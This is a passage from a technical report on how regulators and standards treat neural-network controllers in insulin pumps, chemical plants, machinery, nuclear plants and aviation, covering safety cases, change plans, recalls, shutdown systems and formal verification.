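FDA also names "failure to correctly determine the root cause of device malfunctions" as a separate risk, and requires tested logging to address it. At a minimum, the controller must store its commands and the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and users' responses to them, and any gain or loss of a connection. From that record, an investigator could establish that the controller ordered 2.5 units and that the pump confirmed the order, but could not replay the decision, because the list omits the glucose readings, the controller's stored memory and the version of its weights. FDA says the record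 is for auditing communication between devices, which may come from different companies. To find the cause of a bad dose, a maker would have to store considerably more than the regulation requires.

### Standards for software and for risk

Manufacturers usually follow IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, to show that they developed their software properly. The standard has three safety classes, and a dosing controller normally falls into the strictest, class C, because a failure could kill a patient. The manufacturer has to document the requirements, divide the software into units, document each unit's detailed design, check the code against that design, and link requirements and risk controls to tests.

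Detailed design is the stage that most clearly presumes readable code. The program that runs a small network is easy to document, since it is little more than a loop that multiplies and adds. But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and no part of a written design corresponds to any individual weight. A developer can treat the whole network as a single unit with specified inputs, outputs and limits, and then test it or prove the limits. That probably satisfies the wording of the requirement, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the right answer on untested inputs, as a detailed design normally does. The closest substitute is a full record of the training data, the objective and the training program. A reviewer could then notice, for example, that the training simulations didn't include patients sleeping on their sensors.

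ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the maker to list hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks and check what remains. Nobody can estimate how often a systematic software fault will cause a failure, so the guidance in IEC 62304 advises makers to assume that the software will fail (a probability of 1). This helps makers of learned controllers, because they do not have to estimate how often the software will fail.

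The risk analysis for a network has to assume the worst output it can produce. Doses within an hourly limit can still add up to an overdose overnight, so the obvious protection is a guard that counts active insulin. IEC 62304 allows a lower safety class for software if something outside it prevents the serious harm. The strictest requirements could therefore apply to a guard on separate hardware, and its makers could meet them because the guard is ordinary code.

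ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Makers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. An alarm that a sleeping patient has to answer is a weak control by this ranking. The maker must also check whether each protective measure creates new hazards. This check matters a great deal for insulin pumps.

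FDA issued separate guidance in 2023 for devices that automatically adjust treatment based on measurements of the body. It covers questions familiar to control engineers, such as how far the measured quantity overshoots its target, whether the loop is stable, when the device should fall back to a simpler mode, and how well any simulated patients represent real ones. Engineers answer some of these questions for conventional controllers by analysing the equations. For a neural network, they would need simulations or the closed-loop proofs described earlier, which do not yet cover a realistic patient over a full day.

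### Clinical evidence

The clinical requirements do not depend on how the controller is coded. FDA requires data from the device's intended users in realistic situations, and a controller without evidence in children must carry a warning against use in children.

When Tandem Diabetes Care announced Canadian approvals for its Control-IQ systems, it described the trials supporting their use in two new groups. In a randomized trial with more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the newer Control-IQ+ and 0.3 points with people's existing insulin treatment. In another trial, pregnant women with type 1 diabetes spent about three hours more per day in their target range than women on standard care. The company reports no cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, in the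 type 2 trial. Even if all 300 people had used the device, zero cases would rule out only rates above about one per 100 people over the length of the trial, by the 3/n formula.

The FDA can require the maker to collect data after sale to watch for rare harms. MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA authorised the first controller of this type, it warned that the system could still make wrong calculations and issue wrong commands, despite having been assessed for reliability. A learned controller would face the same standard of clinical evidence, but its trial would cover only one set of weights, so the trial's value would depend on what the maker may change afterwards.

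### A safety case for an artificial pancreas

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. FDA has suggested since 2014 that makers of infusion pumps submit one. Bagheri and colleagues found that their glucose-predicting network broke every physiological rule they first tested, and they included that work in a safety case for an artificial pancreas that uses machine learning. They call their results preliminary, and the case is useful mainly for showing where such an argument fails.

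The first claim is that the dosing algorithm is safe if the network's predictions are accurate. The second is that the network itself is safe and effective, and it has two parts: one about how the network was developed and one about how it behaves once it is part of the whole system.

The argument is weakest where the dosing algorithm relies on the network's predictions. The algorithm needs accurate predictions at every step, but the main evidence is a typical error of 3 mg/dL over the test data, and one large error at the wrong moment could produce a dangerous dose. Checks on the network during use might catch such an error, but these are part of the claim about the whole system, which Bagheri and colleagues don't develop. They also don't examine their assumption that the requirements for the dosing algorithm are adequate.

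The team simulated 30 virtual patients but removed 10 of them, including half of the children, because their records contained negative glucose values. The data included no elderly patients, no one over 118 kg, and no exercise. Only 0.11% of samples, about 250 out of 230,000, showed low glucose. This nevertheless counts in the safety case as meeting the requirement for patients who often have very high or low glucose.

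Two different medical requirements are given to the verifier as the same formula, which contradicts another claim, that the formulas match the requirements exactly. One requirement is that insulin takes time to lower glucose, and the other is that the concentration of insulin in the blood peaks after a certain time. The network does not output insulin concentration, so no formula about its predictions could express the second requirement.

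A maker could fix the argument's main weakness by relying on a verified guard that limits the dose whatever the network predicts. Safety against an overdose would then no longer depend on accurate predictions. Accuracy would mostly affect how well the device controls glucose, and average error is reasonable evidence of that.

Bagheri and colleagues do not resolve how to maintain a safety case for a model that keeps learning in use, when both the data and the network would change after reviewers had read the argument.

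### Changes agreed in advance

Ordinarily, a maker needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a dosing network would almost certainly count. A predetermined change control plan is a way to get approval for certain changes before making them. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance issued that August, the plan should have three parts:

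- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce each change in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

For an insulin network, the planned change might be to retrain once a year on data from additional nights, with the same inputs and the same number of weights. The methods section would name the data and the tests, which might include a proof that the dose stays below 4 units per hour, a bound of 0.05 units per hour on how far any ordinary dose may differ from that of the version tested in the clinical trial, and a case-by-case comparison on recorded nights. If a retrained network failed any test, the maker would keep the old one. The assessment would cover what could go wrong, such as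 dosing that improves overnight but gets worse for missed meals. The methods for comparing two networks described in the previous section suit this purpose well because they can express "no important change" as a number that FDA can agree to beforehand.

A plan can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use and that the maker can describe and test. Retraining for the same group of patients could qualify, and adding support for a new glucose sensor might too. Extending a controller from adults to toddlers would normally need a new submission. A plan also gives limited help with unexpected faults. If the maker had agreed in advance to retrain on newly discovered failures, it could correct the invented overdose under the plan, but the plan probably wouldn't cover adding a new guard.

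A controller that keeps learning in one patient is much harder to validate. A maker could in principle propose one, because the guidance does not exclude changes that happen automatically or differ between devices. But the patient's own data cannot show that last night's update was safe. A pump that doses every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week, fewer than the roughly 2,800 weights in the miniature AIDANET network, and the readings that follow depend on the controller's own doses. After 30 nights without a severe low, the 3/n formula rules out only a rate of severe lows above one night in ten.

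Letting the device adjust a few settings within limits is more promising than letting it change its weights freely. For example, the weights could stay fixed while the device learns one personal factor that multiplies every dose. The small dosing network's maximum is 3.4 units per hour, so any factor up to 1.15 keeps the dose at or below 3.91, within the limit of 4. Before selling the device, the maker could prove this for the whole range of factors and test the closed loop at both ends of the range and in between. Some conventional systems already adapt to their users by adjusting a few settings under written rules. A plan for unrestricted changes to the weights would need a verifier and a large set of test cases to run before every update, and FDA seems unlikely to accept that for insulin on present evidence.

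In January 2025, FDA published a broader draft guidance on device software that uses AI. It covers the whole life of a device and recommends that makers describe their training and test data, the model, its performance in different groups of patients, and their plans for monitoring it after sale. This comes closer than IEC 62304 to describing how a learned controller is made. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its lower-priority B-list. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and FDA does not appear to have issued a final text by December. The final version would still contain only non-binding recommendations, so the practical effect of the delay is uncertainty about what reviewers will expect.

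### When a device on sale causes harm

Since February 2026, FDA's quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. The standard distinguishes corrective action, which removes the cause of a problem that has occurred, from preventive action, which removes the cause of one that has not occurred yet. For a corrective action, the maker must review the problem, determine its cause, decide what to do, carry it out, check that the change does not make the device less safe, and later check that it worked.

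To "determine its cause", a maker does not have to explain the network's weights. For the invented overdose, the maker could reasonably record two causes: the training data contained no nights with a compressed sensor, and the guard capped single doses regardless of how far glucose would fall. The maker can change both. "The network misclassified the readings" would be a poor entry because it restates the failure and points to no action. For a retrained network, the last two checks require the kind of evidence listed at the end of the previous section.

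A US device manufacturer must report incidents without waiting to learn the cause. It generally has 30 days to tell FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. It normally has ten working days to report correcting or removing devices to reduce a risk to health.

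The sensor, controller and pump in an insulin system may come from three companies, and a user may complain to the wrong one. FDA therefore requires a plan that divides complaint handling, adverse-event reporting and investigations among the manufacturers.

### The Tandem Mobi recall

In November 2026 Tandem recalled certain Mobi insulin pumps because they could report a blockage when insulin was flowing normally. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October. After a false alarm, the pump stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Someone who needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour and sleeps through the alarm for eight hours would miss 6.4 units.

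Tandem asked customers to stop using the identified pumps and sent new instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps. The summary does not give a cause. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump* (2026), an automatic copy of FDA's database entry, breaks off at "Investigation determined that…", so the full entry presumably contains a finding. Removing only some pumps suggests, but does not prove, a difference between individual pumps, perhaps in a component or production batch. Neither account attributes the fault to a learned component, and the pump, not the dosing algorithm, normally detects blockages.

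The recall is more informative alongside others from the same company, which Recall Atlas also lists. FDA uses class I for recalls where serious harm or death is reasonably likely and class II where it is less likely or the harm is temporary. (These classes run in the opposite direction to the device classes.)

| Date listed | Fault | Recall class |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Certain speakers could fail, silencing alerts and stopping insulin | I |
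| October 2025 | Software could give an unexpected automatic correction dose | II |
| November 2025 | Software could falsely report a failed vibration motor | I |
| April 2026 | The Czech user guide contained translation errors | II |
| November 2026 | False blockage alarms could stop insulin | I |

All three class I recalls concern pumps that could stop delivering insulin, and in two of them a check meant to protect the patient had raised a false alarm. The unexpected correction dose, the fault closest to a bad decision by a dosing controller, was in class II, although it affected 122,958 units according to PlainRecalls. A maker that adds a guard to a learned controller therefore has to count every unnecessary stop, whether caused by the guard or by the fallback that takes over, as a possible injury.

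Makers can correct some software faults quickly once they find them. For the false motor failure, Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports a new software version and four serious injuries as of early November. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes that recall as a correction rather than a removal, so users could keep their pumps. A maker could send users a retrained network in the same way, but would have more to prove first.

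Tandem's dosing algorithm can also be switched off when it fails. In February 2025, a fault in Control-IQ+ could give the algorithm the wrong glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data. Users were told to turn Control-IQ+ off immediately and let the pump follow their programmed insulin profile. FDA's record lists 85 units and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". That may be enough to classify a recall, but it doesn't show other manufacturers what to avoid. Recording a learned controller's failure as "model retraining" would be equally uninformative. A learned controller would also need a fallback like the insulin profile, which protects patients while the cause is still unknown.

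### Two sets of rules in Europe

The European Union treats these devices more strictly than the United States. Its Medical Device Regulation places closed-loop systems that use their own measurements to decide treatment in class III, the highest class. A notified body (an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products) must examine the technical documentation and clinical evidence before the device goes on sale.

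The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. A neural network that sets insulin doses would meet both conditions. A PID controller probably falls outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Replacing a conventional controller with a neural network could therefore bring the device under the Act, even if the network imitates the controller almost perfectly.

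The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate approval and can keep one set of documents. The Act requires risk management, representative training data, automatic logging, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. None of these requirements depends on readable code, and the data requirement covers training data, which IEC 62304 largely leaves out. Human oversight is difficult for an insulin pump because its user is asleep for a third of the day. In practice, it would have to consist of alarms, an off switch and a fallback that works unattended.

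The Act also has its own version of the change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified in advance and the notified body assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment. Makers must also reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs distort the data it later learns from, as can happen when a controller learns from glucose readings that its own doses have shaped.

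These high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most high-risk requirements would apply to them only through later rules under device law. If lawmakers adopt that change, the 2028 date may matter much less for insulin controllers.

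Devices already on sale when the duties begin do not have to comply until their makers change the design significantly. A company that launched a learned controller in early 2028 could stay outside the new requirements by leaving the controller's weights unchanged. Retraining the controller to correct a fault might make the requirements apply, unless the authorities considered the correction too small to be a significant change.

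## Certifying learned controllers in industrial plants

An insulin pump usually relies on one controller, but a chemical plant has two separate systems. A control system adjusts valves and pumps from minute to minute to keep production going. A safety instrumented system monitors a few critical measurements and shuts equipment down if one crosses a set limit. On a distillation column, the safety system might consist of a pressure sensor, a small dedicated computer and a valve that cuts off the steam. It has its own parts so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it.

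Process safety depends on separating the control system from the shutdown system. Engineers assume the control system will sometimes fail and rely on the shutdown system to prevent an accident when it does, so the strictest software rules apply to the shutdown system. A plant owner can let a learned controller run production without proving that it never makes a dangerous mistake, as ENEOS Materials did at Yokkaichi.

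### Ten demands a year instead of one

Engineers call each occasion on which the shutdown system has to act a demand. The basic calculation is

accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the shutdown fails on a demand

The table applies it to a shutdown system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

| Demands a year | Accidents | Failure chance needed for one accident in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
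| 0.1 | One in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | One in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | One in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 |

A new controller can therefore make a plant ten times more dangerous without any change to the shutdown system. This could easily happen with reinforcement learning. If the controller is rewarded for output or saved energy, and the most profitable conditions are close to the limit, it will learn to work close to the limit. Suppose pressure readings are normally distributed around their target. About one reading in 32,000 exceeds a limit four standard deviations above the target, but one in 740 exceeds a limit three above, which is over 40 times as often. A controller that also reduced the standard deviation by a quarter would restore the original rate, so better control can make up for a smaller margin.

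The simple multiplication is too pessimistic for some hardware faults. Suppose the shutdown valve sticks unnoticed about once in 500 years and staff test it once a year. A stuck valve then goes undetected for six months on average, which gives the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. At ten demands a year, the first demand after the valve sticks will probably cause an accident and reveal the fault. Accidents can't be more frequent than stuck valves, and their rate is about one in 560 years. The tenfold increase still applies to faults that depend on the demand, such as a valve that is too slow for an unusually fast rise in pressure. IEC 61508 allows for the difference by switching to a target per hour when a function has more than one demand a year.

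A rising demand rate is at least easy to notice. If a plant used to have one demand a year, the chance of three or more in six months is about 1.4%. At ten a year it is 88%, so three shutdowns in a new controller's first six months would be a clear warning. By the 3/n formula, three years without a demand are enough to show that the rate is below one a year, while showing directly that accidents happen less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without an accident. The owner still needs evidence that the shutdown system works, but that evidence doesn't depend on the learned controller.

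### Where else the division weakens

The two systems may share equipment. If both read the same gauge and it sticks, both get a wrong reading, as the tank's network and guard did. Sharing a valve is just as bad, because the valve may be stuck open when the shutdown system tries to close it.

A shutdown limit also depends on assumptions about how fast a hazard can develop. The tank in the section on guards had to start closing its valve at 9.4 m because its level could rise by at most 0.2 m per minute. Suppose a learned controller learns to open a second inlet to fill the tank faster, and the level rises by 0.3 m per minute. Even if the shutdown system starts closing both inlets at 9.4 m, the level can reach 10.3 m, and the tank overflows. Operators may never have used both inlets together, so the engineers who chose the limit may not have considered that case. The owner should repeat the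 hazard analysis for everything the controller can physically do, or restrict the controller to what the old analysis covered.

Frequent shutdowns reduce production, and restarting a plant is often riskier than running it steadily. Staff who are tired of unnecessary shutdowns may also be tempted to bypass the system that causes them.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

IEC 61511 applies the approach of IEC 61508 to the process industries. To prevent systematic faults, both standards require engineers to write down the safety requirements, design the software to meet them, review and test each stage, and have people with some independence assess the result. IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), from "not recommended" to "highly recommended". The favoured techniques include modular design, coding rules, static analysis and tracing every requirement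 to code and tests. Using artificial intelligence to correct faults, an old entry in the standard, is "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

Engineers can apply some of these techniques to a network without making it any safer. Test coverage, for example, measures how much of the code the tests have run. When glucose is steady at 40 mg/dL above target, one hidden unit of the small dosing network is on and the other is off, so this single input runs every line of the program and takes both branches. Engineers therefore reach 100% coverage with one test but learn almost nothing about the weights.

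IEC 61511 also restricts programming languages. Plant engineers normally write shutdown logic in a limited language, such as ladder diagrams or function blocks, in which a colleague can read a rule like "close the valve if two of the three pressure sensors read high". Software in a general-purpose language must follow the stricter procedures of IEC 61508. Fink and colleagues write that IEC 61511 doesn't consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems. This does not seem to have changed, since IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), a pack sold under the number 61511:2026, contains only parts published between 2016 and 2020.

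IEC 61511 is less strict about the control system, but it limits how reliable an owner can claim that system is. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, engineers may not assume that it causes a dangerous situation less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A learned controller should probably be assigned a higher rate at first. Even four years at Yokkaichi without a demand on the safety system would only support a claimed rate of about one demand every 16 months.

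### Classes of AI in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the first international document to connect these standards with machine learning. As a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical reprint, sorts each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes what the AI does.

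| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that orders a shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that diagnoses faults in the safety system |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps to design the shutdown rule |
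| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A production controller that changes the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program that forecasts sales |

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. In class I, existing safety standards are enough. In class II, they are not, but engineers can identify extra methods that make the system safe enough. In class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Parts of one product can fall into different classes, since the ordinary code that runs a neural network can be class I while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

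Existing standards cover class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A to C. TR 5469 identifies no adequate approach for class III at those levels. Any class is acceptable at level D. Learning during operation is possible only at level D, so a safety function, or anything that affects one, has to use a model that stopped learning before it went into service.

The example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a learned production controller seems to fit. On a strict reading, TR 5469 therefore offers no route for a class III controller, even when a separate system handles shutdowns. An owner could try to reach level D, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Fixed limits on the controller's output, like those at Yokkaichi, might provide the behaviour control. The owner would also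 have to design the shutdown system for the highest demand rate the controller could cause within those limits. It is unclear whether an assessor would accept this.

A small network with a proven output limit looks like a good candidate for class II, although TR 5469 sets no threshold for size or proof. The class depends on whether available methods achieve the properties the application needs. The same network could be class II if its only requirement were "never open the valve more than halfway" and class III if its requirement were "recognise every dangerous mixture".

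### The unfinished successor

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, says engineers should use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a design tool. Part 3 will give worked examples. Its committee draft was open for comment until 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. No part of TS 22440 seems to have been published yet.

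The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reproduces a draft scope for the third edition, which covers class I algorithms directly and class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs such algorithms. Voting on the third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition, closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's page of the same title (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

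If the final text keeps this wording, a manufacturer will for the first time have a recognised way to use a trained network in a safety function under IEC 61508. Small networks could qualify if TS 22440 allows a proof over the whole input range as evidence. If it mainly requires documents about data and training, a manufacturer could comply using a network that nobody has proved anything about.

### An account from CERN

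Fink and colleagues write mostly as engineers at CERN. Their review lists projects there that use neural networks to correct radiation monitor readings, align parts of the Large Hadron Collider, steer beams and imitate a model predictive controller for a cooling tower.

CERN's engineers wanted to know whether the cooling tower's network could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range. Verifiers normally prove that something never happens, so the engineers asked for a proof that the network never chooses those speeds. A counterexample is then the result they hoped for, because it is a concrete situation in which the network does choose one. This check can find a controller that has stopped using part of its equipment, which checking an upper limit on fan speed would not reveal.

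Fink and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to writing the specification. A safety engineer identifies a danger from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into constraints such as temperature bounds, and a formal methods specialist translates those into logic. The three use different vocabularies and often misunderstand each other, so they usually have to repeat the process several times. CERN would like tools that safety and control engineers can use without a formal methods specialist.

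None of the verification methods they compare suits every purpose. They found that model checking, which explores a system's possible states and can express very detailed rules, works poorly on large networks, but it can examine the code for the final device and catch errors introduced in translation. Barrier and Lyapunov functions suit continuous tasks such as temperature control, but are hard to construct for large networks.

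The review is better evidence of obstacles than of success. It reports no network in a safety function at CERN and no operating record, and it lists applying the new standards to CERN's own projects as future work. CERN has its own verification specialists and is still only at the first steps, so an ordinary chemical company is unlikely to be further along.

### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. It covers equipment with moving parts, such as compressors, centrifuges and robots, but other laws cover most of a distillation column.

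Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but six categories need an independent assessment. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The text quoted by IBF Solutions requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves as intended. The regulation also requires such machinery to stay within its defined task and movement space, and to record data on its safety-related decisions, which the operator keeps for a year. The stated purpose of these records is to show that the machine complies, but they would also help investigators after an accident.

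It is unclear whether a network with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. The wording about "intended evolution" after sale suggests that it does not, since frozen weights do not evolve. The blog has no legal authority, but a manufacturer that wrongly assumes that such a network is exempt could sell a machine without a compulsory assessment. Asking for the assessment is the safer choice until the Commission or a court settles the question.

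The law changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. A company that sells a learned safety component in 2027 therefore has to meet the regulation's general safety requirements before the detailed ones for AI exist.

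The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to exclude AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that saves energy in a compressor is excluded on this basis, but it may count as a safety component if it could damage the compressor and injure someone. The manufacturer would presumably argue that a separate shutdown system prevents the injury, so the controller's failure alone endangers nobody. The text does not specify whether that protection counts.

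### Security agencies, nuclear regulators and aviation

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives non-binding advice to owners of critical infrastructure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment.

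CISA and its partners are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such systems. They are more open to smaller models, and mention that some local controllers already run lightweight pre-trained ones for tasks such as spotting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state. For AI that controls equipment directly, they recommend limiting what it does without a person involved and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that operators may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, and consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for these plants.

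Human involvement works well when the AI only gives advice, as the Yokkaichi controller did for its first six months. It protects less once the controller moves the valves itself. The agencies acknowledge that problems can then escalate before operators notice them, and an operator who has watched a controller work correctly for a year is likely to notice late. An automatic fallback does not depend on an operator's attention, but it works only if engineers have chosen the right threshold and kept the conventional controller up to date.

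Nuclear regulators have a similar position. In a joint paper published in September 2024, regulators from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States ask designers to consider how much the AI decides without a person and how serious its failure would be, and to keep using established protections such as redundancy and several independent layers of defence. The paper neither bans AI nor sets a test for approving it. This approach leaves room for AI in maintenance planning or inspection. A learned reactor shutdown function would be far harder to justify, especially in Britain, where regulators already limit the reliability that anyone may claim for conventional safety software.

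This division is harder to use in aviation, because an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of closing the steam valve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore focused more on the learned component itself. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists or works in a team with a person, and leaves more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning for later. It introduces "learning assurance", in which developers show that the data cover the intended conditions, that training was controlled and that the model performs well on new data. This partly replaces the usual tracing of requirements to code. In November 2025, EASA opened a first formal proposal based on this work for comment. Under the Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers must also take the AI Act's requirements into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components.

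The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process for certifying machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The process, still a draft in late 2025, concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, the same restriction that TR 5469 puts on safety functions. If it succeeds, industrial standards could borrow from it, but the cost might be hard to bear for a plant that needs only one copy of a controller and can't spread the cost over hundreds of identical units, as an aircraft maker can.

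### A network inside the shutdown system

Most shutdown functions don't need a neural network. A rule such as "close the steam valve above 12 bar" fits on one line, and staff can test it with a hand pump and a gauge. Its meaning will still be clear in twenty years, after the people who installed it have retired. A network would need new evidence whenever a change to the plant required retraining. If it were trained on the same data as the production controller, both might miss the same unusual event, which would reduce the benefit of separating them.

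A shutdown function makes one decision from the current readings, so a verifier could check a small neural network for this task over its whole input range without a model of the plant. But the verifier needs a formula for the states in which the network must shut the plant down, and engineers who have a complete formula could program it directly instead of training a network.

A network is easier to justify when the formula leaves some cases undecided. Suppose a reactor must always shut down if any temperature exceeds 150°C, and never needs to if all of them are below 120°C. In between, a runaway reaction may appear as a pattern across several sensors before any single reading is alarming. Engineers could train a small network to recognise the pattern, and prove that it always shuts the reactor down when any reading is above 150°C and never does when all are below 120°C. The proof would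 not cover the range in between, where only tests can show whether the network works well.

Some safety functions have no useful formula. A camera that stops a machine when a person comes too close has to recognise people, and current proofs for image networks cover only small changes to one photograph, so developers have to rely on testing. About 3,000 realistic trials without a miss would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is a lot of work but possible. A fence or a light beam may be simpler.

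The reactor's owner can run the network and the conventional rule side by side, with either able to shut the reactor down. If the network misses a runaway, the rule is still as reliable as before, provided that the network cannot block it. Even a moderately reliable network is therefore useful. About 30 realistic trials without a miss would show that it catches at least nine runaways in ten. If the two fail independently, adding such a network to a conventional system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 reduces the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, which is what the plant with ten demands a year needed.

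Existing rules allow some use of a learned network as added protection. IEC 61511 lets owners count a protective function outside the safety instrumented system as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, if the function is independent of whatever caused the problem. The network would therefore need hardware separate from the production controller's, and preferably some sensors of its own. TR 5469 places AI that adds protection, but is not critical to achieving acceptable risk, at level C.

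The extra network can still do harm by shutting the reactor down unnecessarily. If it takes a reading every second and raises a false alarm on one reading in a million, it will stop the plant about once every 12 days. Proving that it never acts below 120°C may therefore be worth more than proving that it always acts above 150°C, because the conventional rule already covers that case.
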